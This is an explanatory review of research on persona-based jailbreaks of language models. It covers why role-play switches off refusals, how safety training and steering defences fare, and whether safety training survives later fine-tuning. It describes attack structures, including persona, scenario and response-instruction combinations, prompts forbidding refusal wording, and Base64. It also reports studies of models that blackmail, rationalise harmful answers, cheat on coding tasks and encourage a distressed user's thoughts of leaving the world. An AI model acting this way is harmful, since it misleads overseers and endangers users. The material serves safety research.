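| GPT-5.2 | 23.36 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5.2 with the notes | 35.60 | 84.0 |

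These jailbreak results don't show whether preference training holds up against personas. The experiment's description lists three attacks, including AIM, which uses a persona, but the results cover only the two that hide a request in a cipher or in computer code. AIM results have been published for SaRFT, even though it left much smaller models far from safe.

The role-play scores probably overstate the improvement too. The figures for SaRFT in the same comparison match those of Zhao and colleagues, so the score is apparently the same measure of word overlap with reference answers. The good replies in the notes raise this score most, and without them Kimi-K2's score fell from 35.42 to 26.51. Examples in a character's established style will bring a model's wording closer to the reference answers.

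The method's notes are plain text, so a developer can move them to another model, which would help a company that changes models often. Notes developed with GPT-5.2 raised Kimi-K2's refusals under jailbreaks from 62.5% to 70.2%. Notes developed with Kimi-K2 raised GPT-5.2's refusals only from 79.6% to 80.6%. The experiment doesn't show whether notes written for one character protect a new one, which is the case that motivated the method.

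Some evidence also suggests that instructions in a prompt protect less than training does. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* described LRC-4B's safe character in the system prompt, without any training, and average attack success fell from 37.2% to 33.0%. Training the character into the model lowered it to 18.8%. The Baidu notes are more detailed and were used with much larger models, so the gap may be smaller there, but nobody has tested the notes against training using the same model and personas.

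The Baidu study's closest test of personas uses its own attacker, which writes requests designed to exploit a particular character's background. The researchers saved the attacker and the defender at several stages and tested them against each other, using 100 harmful requests each time. The model without notes refused 71% of requests from the round-250 attacker and 62% from the stronger round-1,000 attacker. Adding the notes from 1,000 rounds raised the second figure to 76%, only five points above the rate the model had achieved without notes against the earlier attacker.

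## Why can a persona switch off a refusal the model has learned?

Qwen2.5-7B had learned to refuse harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers to nearly all of them when used with the personas from Li and colleagues' search. Something about the personas kept it from refusing as it had learned to.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for such failures, the first of which they called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. The DAN prompt does this by giving many instructions for playing the character and requiring each answer to begin with the character's name. Training normally rewards a model for following such instructions, and once an answer has begun in DAN's voice, a refusal is an unlikely continuation.

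The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Safety training uses much less varied text than the training before it, so a model can understand kinds of prompt it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 answered about a third of them, compared with 3% in plain English.

If a persona works because the model's objectives compete, the persona's demands should matter most. A character ordered never to refuse should be more dangerous than an equally unfamiliar one without that order, and might switch off the refusal even if it had appeared in the safety training. If a persona works because the safety training didn't cover characters like it, its unfamiliarity should matter most, and adding similar characters to the training data should make the model refuse again.

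### The reward example with a persona

The made-up reward example can show both problems. The reward for a safe reply was 2 higher than for a harmful one and β was 1, so training multiplied the odds of a harmful reply (its probability divided by that of a safe one) by exp(−2), or about 0.135.

If a persona raises the share of harmful replies before training from 20% to 70%, the same training leaves 24% of replies harmful instead of 3.3%. The table also shows the results if the reward model detects the harm only partly, or not at all, when a character is speaking.

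| Illustrative case | Harmful before | Gap between rewards | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 20% | 2 | 3.3% |
| Persona, harm fully registered | 70% | 2 | 24% |
| Persona, harm half registered | 70% | 1 | 46% |
| Persona, harm not registered | 70% | 0 | 70% |

In the 24% case, the reward reduces the odds of a harmful reply by the same factor as before, but those odds start higher. A developer could get back to 3.3% by widening the gap between the rewards from 2 to about 4.2, or by lowering β to about 0.47. Neither change helps in the last case, because the gap there is zero and scaling it up leaves it at zero.

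The 24% case is a simple illustration of competing objectives, and the 70% case of mismatched generalisation. Wei and colleagues trace the first problem to the training objective, which includes the KL penalty. Even during safety training, the penalty keeps the model close to a starting model that readily plays characters.

But researchers can't identify the cause from the final share alone. Suppose the reward model does penalize the harm but adds 2 points for staying in character, and the safe reply drops the character. Both replies then score +1, and the share again stays at 70%, this time because objectives compete. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to vary the prompt or look inside the model.

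### Recognising harm without refusing

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect that it is harmful and then respond to that by refusing. The model converts each token it reads into a long list of numbers, called its internal state, and updates the list at each layer. If the average state for harmful requests differs from the average for similar harmless ones, the model has detected something connected with harm, but that difference may not lead to a refusal.

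In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied which of these steps fails in role-play. They took harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and, for each, wrote a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They put both into four role-play prompts, each with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the response. The personas were professionals, such as a military intelligence officer, so the results may not carry over to villains like the Joker.

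Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters refused 41.0% to 99.4% of harmful requests without role-play, depending on the model and benchmark, and 0% to 10.4% with it. For three models, the plain prompts included a standard system message that the role-play prompts lacked, which may account for part of the drop. Gemma-2-9B had no system message in either condition, and its refusal rate on AdvBench still fell from 52.7% to 4.2%.

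The researchers then measured the difference between harmful and harmless requests at two points, the words of the request and the marker just before the answer. If r is the difference without role-play and d is the difference with it, the score is:

score = (d · r) / (r · r)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. For example, if each list had only two numbers, r = (2, 0) and d = (1.6, 0.5) would give 3.2/4 = 0.8, meaning that role-play has preserved 80% of the original difference. If d were (0.2, 0.4), the score would be 0.1. The next table gives the real scores in the later layers of the three models that sometimes kept refusing.

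| Where and when | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| At the request, refusal lost | 0.75–0.80 | 0.79–0.85 |
| Before the answer, refusal lost | 0.09–0.14 | 0.17–0.25 |
| Before the answer, refusal kept | 0.26–0.30 | 0.35–0.40 |

Most of the difference remains at the request, but little remains just before the answer begins. More remains at that point when the model still refuses. The failure therefore seems to occur between recognising harm and refusing.

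Two features of the experiment may exaggerate this pattern. These models process text from left to right, so instructions that follow the request can affect only the later measurement, not the one taken at the request. The role-play prompts can also produce harmful answers to harmless requests. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with a security-exercise scenario and response instructions, an AI judge found harmful content in 31.4% of the answers to harmless requests. If harmful and harmless requests lead to similar answers, the measured difference between them will shrink whether or not refusal has changed.

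Chowdhury and colleagues also tested cause and effect by editing the model's internal state just before it answered, without changing the prompt. Restoring the missing difference brought back refusals that role-play had removed, and the best settings brought back all of them. Removing the difference when the model received harmful requests without role-play stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. These tests were exploratory because the researchers designed and tested the edits on the same requests.

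A narrower test on Llama used 258 requests set aside for evaluation, although most had appeared in earlier analyses. Replacing the output of three attention heads, which pass information between tokens, reduced harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points. An AI judge labelled the answers, and at least 145 of its 516 labels would have to be wrong for the effect to disappear.

One edit that reduced harmful answers also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so the edits are not ready to use as a defence.

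### A persona does little by itself

Chowdhury and colleagues also tried all eight combinations of the three parts of the prompt. The table gives average percentages for the three smaller models. The remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful.

| Parts added to the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 |
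| Response instructions | 26.4 | 64.6 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9 | 40.3 |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8 | 23.7 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 |

The persona alone raised the rate of harmful answers by less than 4 percentage points. It added 31.2 points when the prompt already had a scenario, 24.5 when it had response instructions, and 14.4 when it had both. If the separate effects of the three parts added up, the full prompt would produce harmful answers about 35.5% of the time, less than half the actual rate.

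Competing objectives could explain why combining a persona, a scenario and detailed orders gets past a refusal, since each part adds an instruction that the model would break by refusing. Safety data may also include many personas and scenarios but rarely combine them with detailed orders. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports this second explanation, reporting that combined attacks can get past safety training because the training overfits to the patterns in its data.

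### Strengthening refusal isn't enough

If a persona only weakened refusal, strengthening refusal should fix the problem. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tried strengthening it in Falcon-Mamba-7B. Most language models are transformers, which use attention to draw on earlier tokens directly. Falcon-Mamba instead keeps a running summary that it updates with each token.

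A role-play prompt got harmful answers to 81.5% of requests. Strengthening the internal signal for refusal lowered this to 38.0%, and suppressing the signal for the persona lowered it only to 79.5%. Doing both lowered it to 17.5%.

Strengthening refusal alone seems to have fallen short because the prompt still described the character, whose influence returned as the answer went on. In a related test that strengthened refusal in several layers, 169 of 200 answers opened with a disclaimer, up from 13, but 28 explicitly turned from the disclaimer to harmful help. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore treat the persona added in role-play as a separate problem from the strength of refusal.

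They also compared the directions of two changes in a model's internal state, the one that accompanies refusing and the one that accompanies taking on the persona. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. In three models that aren't transformers, the cosines were −0.30, −0.30 and −0.49, so the persona pushed partly against refusal. In two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they were +0.65 and +0.74.

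The apparent sharp divide between architectures is partly due to where the researchers took the readings. For the transformers, they used the running total to which every layer adds its output, while for the others they used the new output before the model adds it to the total. At the nearest equivalent place in the transformers, the output of attention, the cosines lay between −0.11 and +0.17. The architectures still differ there, but by much less.

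Suppressing the persona also suppresses some of the refusal at points in the model where the persona and refusal directions overlap. At the attention output, the two directions are nearly independent. Even so, suppressing the persona and strengthening refusal together worked only partly on Mistral, where it lowered attack success from 86.0% to 51.0%, and it failed on two other architectures. In another test on Mistral, strengthening refusal alone raised the success rate of role-play attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%.

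### Drifting away from the assistant

The helpful assistant that answers by default is also a character, which a model learns after pretraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer 240 questions, both as themselves and in 275 roles. They subtracted the average internal state for the roles from the average for the default assistant, which gave a direction called the assistant axis. Roles such as consultant and reviewer are near the assistant's end of the axis, and roles such as ghost and bard are near the other end.

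Persona-based jailbreaks got harmful answers from these models between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. When the researchers pushed the models' internal state towards the assistant persona, harmful answers became less common. In most cases the models gave harmless advice on the same subject, and refusals rose only slightly.

A model that has moved further from its assistant persona tends to answer harmful requests more often, but the link is only moderate. The researchers gave Qwen 3 32B a role and an unrelated question, then a harmful request. The model's distance from the assistant persona after the first answer had a correlation of between 0.39 and 0.52 with how often it answered the harmful request. Playing an angel moved the model about as far from the assistant persona as playing a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

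The models also drifted when nobody had given them a persona. Lu and colleagues had other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant when discussing code or helping with writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one example, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B and spoke of leaving the world behind, and the model encouraged the idea.

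A model's position depended mainly on the latest message. Its content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a dealer in inside information and gave unethical advice. After the user asked several practical questions, it returned to the assistant's range and refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

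To limit drift, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis for the model's state. If the minimum is 2, the system raises a state at 0.5 to 2 and leaves a state at 3 unchanged. This reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering overall performance on four general tests. However, none of these tests measured how well the models played characters. Most characters in a companion app are supposed to be far from the assistant, so a limit that made the Joker safe might also make him sound out of character.

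The researchers found that the axis exists before a model learns to be an assistant, and they conclude that later training only "loosely tethers" the model to the assistant persona. The KL-penalised formula gives some reason to expect this, since training makes other characters less likely without removing them.

### Which preference pairs would help?

One of Wei and colleagues' tests separates the two explanations fairly well. They gave GPT-4 harmful requests with instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, and 25% of the requests succeeded. When they reversed the instructions, so that an apology was welcome, none succeeded. The two prompts were about equally unusual, so poor coverage can't explain the difference, and what the instructions required must have mattered.

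Wei and colleagues' results for Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, show that the range of prompts covered by refusal training matters too. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. The AIM persona succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. They say that every role-play attack failed on Claude, although their table lists a 9% success rate for one "developer mode" prompt. Other kinds of attack still worked. Claude also refused a harmless request when it was placed inside the role-play prompts, which suggests it had partly learned to refuse the format.

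The evidence from inside models rules out only the simplest version of mismatched generalisation, in which a model can no longer detect that a request is harmful once it is part of a role-play. A model could detect the harm and still never have learned to refuse during role-play. The internal states of the answering model also don't show how a separate reward model would score the reply. Both explanations probably contribute, and they call for different preference data.

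If staying in character competes with avoiding harm, both replies in a preference pair should be in character. For example, the rejected reply could be the Joker's bomb instructions and the preferred reply his speech about panic. If the safe reply drops the character, a labeller's preference for good acting can cancel the penalty for harm, as in the made-up case where both replies score +1. Some rejected replies should also open with a disclaimer and then comply with the harmful request, which labellers would have to read to the end to notice.

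If refusals fail because the training data covers too few kinds of prompt, variety in the data matters more. Preference pairs with personas seem to account for most of the advantage of Li and colleagues' method over plain DPO. But a persona alone did little in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, so a dataset also needs scenarios and response instructions. Twenty personas, 20 scenarios and 20 instructions make 8,000 combinations for a single request, so a developer would have to sample from them. For each harmful request, the dataset should also include a harmless one in the same role-play prompt. The preferred response to the harmless request should be an answer in character rather than a refusal, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse role-play itself.

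Training against drift requires preference pairs that a search for dangerous personas would never produce. The prompt might be a long conversation with a lonely user, with no persona or harmful request. Both replies could be kind, but in one the model would encourage the user to call a friend, while in the other it would promise to be all the company they need.

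## Does the safety training survive further training?

Role-playing models are often safety-trained models that have been trained further on a character's dialogue, on users' ratings or for a skill such as persuasion. A developer may also keep training a model after teaching it to refuse harmful requests while playing a character such as the Joker. In both cases, the effect of the safety training has to survive the later training.

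The formula for KL-penalised training gives a rough estimate of how further training changes the share of harmful replies. In the made-up example, preference training cut that share from 20% to 3.3%, with a reward gap of 2 in favour of safe replies and β at 1. If a second round of training starts from that model, keeps β at 1 and favours harmful replies by 2 points, the share returns to 20%. A gap of 3 raises it to about 40%. If the new reward is the same for harmful and safe replies, the share stays at 3.3%.

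The formula simplifies real training. Plain SFT has no KL penalty, and role-play fine-tuning weakened refusals even though it did not reward harmful content. Still, the formula suggests that the outcome depends heavily on whether the later training rewards what the earlier training discouraged or neither rewards nor penalizes it.

### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied training that works directly against a model's rules. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They first gave it what they call character training, where "character" means the assistant's own character, not a fictional role.

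A written constitution set out five rules: avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The last two look odd, but the original model had neither preference, so they make it easy to see whether the training worked and how long it lasted. The character training had three stages:

- **Documents.** Claude Opus 4.6 wrote at least 13,000 documents about an assistant that follows the rules, and the model trained on 25 million tokens of them.
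- **Supervised examples.** The model answered questions with the constitution in its instructions, and AI judges removed answers that broke a rule. SFT then taught the model to give the remaining answers without seeing the constitution. Maths and programming problems made up more than half of the 5,104 examples.
- **Reinforcement learning.** For 60 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training made the higher-scoring ones more probable.

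Most of the scores in the last stage came from a constitution judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its input was the constitution, the user's message and the final answer, but not the reasoning. The judge rated each rule as followed, broken or not applicable, then rated whether the answer helped the user. An answer that broke no rules and helped the user got a reward of 1, and any other answer got 0. This resembles RLAIF, but the judge scored single answers, so there were no preference pairs and no separate reward model.

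The judge counted an open refusal of a harmful request as helpful, however brief. A role-play developer would probably have to change this part of the setup, because the versions of the constitution that explain the rule most fully tell the model to say that it is declining. The judge might therefore mark down a model playing the Joker that avoids a question about bombs by describing the character's love of panic.

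The opposing training then used each harmful request twice, once in plain form and once rewritten. A different AI judge rewarded full answers to the rewritten requests and penalised full answers to the plain ones. Khursheed and colleagues then tested the models on 313 other harmful requests, rewritten in the same way. They counted an answer as harmful if it would enable at least a serious non-violent crime. The table gives the percentage of rewritten requests that the models answered harmfully. Ranges show the spread between versions of the character-trained model.

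| Model | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.1 | 82 | 92 |
| Character-trained | at most 1.4 | 60 | 85–91 |
| Original, constitution rewarded on other prompts | 8.1 | 67 | not run |
| Character-trained, constitution rewarded on other prompts | at most 1.4 | 16–32 | 57–73 |

The character training slowed the change but did not stop it. After 60 steps, the character-trained models were 22 points behind the original, but after 120 they had almost caught up.

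In the last two rows, the constitution judge scored everything except the rewritten harmful requests, so the model earned reward for following its rules on most prompts and for breaking them on the rest. This delayed the damage to the character-trained models, but they still averaged 65% after 120 steps. A developer who tested them only at step 60 might have thought the damage was under control.

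Tests with plain requests would also have missed the problem, because the models still refused almost all of them. In the original model, harmful answers barely increased when the researchers set the same requests in a fictional scene. The models had learned to give harmful answers mainly in situations where training had rewarded them.

### Why the delay didn't last

The rule against harm can't explain the delay. Khursheed and colleagues repeated the experiment with that rule deleted from the constitution. After 60 steps, the resulting model gave harmful answers to 58.7% of rewritten requests, which is within the range of 55.0% to 64.3% for the three versions with the rule.

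A low starting rate may explain some of it, because reinforcement learning can only reward harmful answers that the model produces. If each answer has an 8.1% chance of being harmful, a group of 16 has about a 74% chance of containing at least one. At 1.4%, that chance is about 20%. These calculations are simplified, because some requests are far more likely than others to get a harmful answer, and the judge also gave partial credit.

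Further training can make a model harmful even if it gave no harmful answers at first. In another run, the researchers put a fixed opening paragraph before otherwise unchanged harmful requests. The original model gave no harmful answers to these prompts, but after 150 training steps the model answered 96% of them harmfully. Partway through, it also answered up to a third of the requests that lacked the paragraph, although this later fell to under 1%. The paragraph was an arbitrary cue, so a character's description could probably serve as one too. Rewarding harmful replies from a single popular villain might then make the model harmful when it plays that villain, while the company's usual tests find no problem.

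### Knowing the rules and excusing the answer

The character-trained models retained their rules. By step 120, 92% of their harmful answers followed reasoning that excused the answer, compared with 34% for the original model. In the example that gives the paper its title, the model's reasoning described a shiv as "just a small weapon". In another, it treated a request about using stolen card details as acceptable because the crime wasn't violent. The original model's reasoning often treated the request as an ordinary exercise and gave no justification.

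Another AI judge assigned these labels, and a check with a judge from a different model family gave much the same result. Khursheed and colleagues point out that a company could watch for such reasoning and catch the change during training. This only works if the model reasons in readable text, which many role-playing models don't do. Role-play might also make the excuses harder to recognise as a warning sign, because "this is only a story" is often true.

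Putting the constitution back into the models' instructions lowered the rate of harmful answers in all 12 runs, but most of the effect of the opposing training remained. This suggests that defences that rely on safety notes in the prompt, like the one developed at Baidu, may work poorly if later training has rewarded the behaviour that the notes forbid.

The reasons behind the rules made little difference either. One version of the constitution gave no reasons, another told the model to obey the rules because they were in the constitution, and a third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. The models trained on each version gave harmful answers about equally often and made excuses in the same way.

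### What lasted

Some of the character training survived. After the opposing training, the original model lied more often on MASK, a test that pressures models to state things they believe to be false, while the character-trained models lied only slightly more than before. The cheese preference mostly survived too. The preference for America often faded, even in runs that never rewarded the model for breaking a rule.

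Those milder runs are closer to what most developers do. In one comparison, the researchers replaced the rewritten harmful requests with ordinary and borderline ones. Harmful answers to rewritten requests rose only to about the original model's level of 8%. That is far below 60%, but the rise cancels most of the reduction that character training had achieved on these requests.

The researchers also tried a second opposing reward, for cheating on programming tasks. After this training, the original model cheated on 38% of tasks in one test, up from 3%, and two character-trained models cheated on 52% and 13%. On short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original. So character training protected behaviour better on tasks unlike the rewarded one than on the rewarded task itself.

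These results come from one modest-sized model, which the researchers put through character training only once for each constitution. To break the rules, they rewarded harmful answers on a quarter of the prompts in each step of the opposing training, which no responsible company would do on purpose. The rewritten requests weren't personas, and nobody in the experiment asked the model to play a part. The study shows that a strong enough opposing reward can overcome this kind of training, but not how quickly an ordinary role-play product would lose its refusals.

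### Changing the method of later training

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, studied the milder case, in which the later training has nothing to do with harm. They fine-tuned models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, and varied the fine-tuning objective, meaning the quantity that training tries to improve. They compared six, including SFT, KL-regularised fine-tuning, and DPO with unsafe answers among the rejected replies. The other three were:

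- Conditional fine-tuning adds a tag for safe or unsafe behaviour to each prompt, and the developer supplies a tag again when using the model.
- Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour, such as faulty logic, to half of the training prompts. The hope is that the model will then misbehave only when asked.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds a preference term to the SFT loss, which widens the gap between safe and unsafe answers.

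The training runs used between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens. Even the largest was small for role-play training. The mixtures that Tang and colleagues used to train models to play villains held about 25,458 examples each, which would exceed 800,000 tokens if the examples averaged more than about 31 tokens. The results at the top of the range are therefore the most relevant to a role-play developer.

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested the models with five simple jailbreaks, including DAN and a one-line instruction to role-play an unrestricted assistant. At budgets of 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the choice of objective made little difference to safety. At larger budgets, the SFT and DPO models became the most vulnerable to DAN, and the ORPO models the least. The paper plots the results for the role-play instruction but doesn't give the numbers.

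When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 800,000 tokens of school mathematics, the average attack success rate was 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting. The model solved 60.0% of the test problems with ORPO and 73.5% with inoculation prompting. A developer who chose ORPO would lose 13.5 percentage points of accuracy for a difference in safety that could easily be noise.

The averages over all budgets are less clear-cut than the paper's conclusions. The table shows attack success rates for the same Llama model, in per cent, with margins of error between 1.0 and 1.9 percentage points.

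| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| Conditional | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Inoculation | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| KL-regularised | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

Outside mathematics, the margins overlap too much for any objective to be clearly better. In mathematics, SFT has the second-lowest rate and KL-regularised training the highest, although the text describes SFT and DPO as consistently more vulnerable. Including small budgets in the average would blur a difference that appears only at large ones, but that alone can't explain why KL-regularised training has a higher rate than SFT.

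The paper prints the DPO loss without the starting model, and so without the built-in KL penalty. If the experiments also used this version, the DPO result provides little evidence about standard DPO.

ORPO's SFT term could plausibly explain its advantage in mathematics. In the earlier DPO example, log-ratios of +2 and −3 gave the same loss as −1 and −6, although the chosen reply had become less probable in the second case. ORPO's SFT term would be 3 points lower in the first case, so making the rejected reply even less likely isn't enough to satisfy the objective. Vennemeyer and colleagues hypothesize that this term anchors the model.

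They also measured persona drift, using questions designed to detect narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, the models began to agree more often with statements expressing these traits, even though they had trained on correct answers to harmless problems. SFT caused the largest shift, and inoculation prompting caused one almost as large. ORPO and the KL penalty caused almost none. A model can therefore resist jailbreaks well while its default personality gets worse, so developers have to measure both.

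None of the models were trained on characters' dialogue, and the jailbreaks were weak. The personas from Li and colleagues' search got harmful answers from the same Llama model 30.2% of the time before any extra training, well above any rate in the table. The study supports keeping some safety pairs in later training, but it doesn't show that they would protect a model being trained to play a villain such as Freddy Krueger.

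### Traits that persisted

Evidence from the AI companies is more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Anthropic's Claude on documents about its constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. In a test where the model could blackmail somebody to get its way, the rate at which it did so fell from 65% to 19%. They report that such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, and that alignment continued to improve during that training.

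Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation, and that much of what it learned there about AIs came from science fiction. Their stories were meant to improve the model's expectations of AI characters in general. A role-playing model almost always has another name, so training that applies beyond the default assistant could be more useful than further training on how Claude should behave. However, the tests involved an AI choosing its own actions, and didn't include a user asking a fictional character for harmful instructions.

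In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded the model for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. They compared this model with a baseline that had the same amount of training without those conversations. Both models then answered health and mental health questions under persona prompts. The table gives their average scores, where higher is better.

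| Prompt | Baseline | Trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Persona giving bad medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Persona giving forbidden mental health replies | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical persona | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful personas did much less damage to the trained model than to the baseline, but the two models responded about equally to the careful persona. This is close to what a role-play developer wants, though none of these personas had a story or a voice to maintain. The reward seems to have mattered more than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on a representative set of alignment and health tests. The training also raised refusals in everyday chats from 1.5% to 2.7%.

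They then took a model that had received the beneficial training and fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell by 0.31, almost as much as the 0.35 lost by a comparison model. On a general test of misalignment, its score fell by only 0.08, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36. The comparison model had not been through any of this reinforcement learning, so the difference may be due to reinforcement learning in general rather than the beneficial traits. Khursheed and colleagues wrongly cite this test as a comparison between models with equal training.

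Other results that Khursheed and colleagues summarise are mixed. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly when the model later learned other skills. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a small fraction of conflicting examples erased the effects of earlier alignment training. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that traits may have lasted in some earlier studies because the later training didn't reward the opposite behaviour.

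Tuning a role-playing model on users' ratings may threaten its safety training more than it appears to. The company doesn't intend to reward harm, but some users may give harmful replies high ratings. If a few users reward manipulation, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the tuning works against the safety training in conversations with those users.
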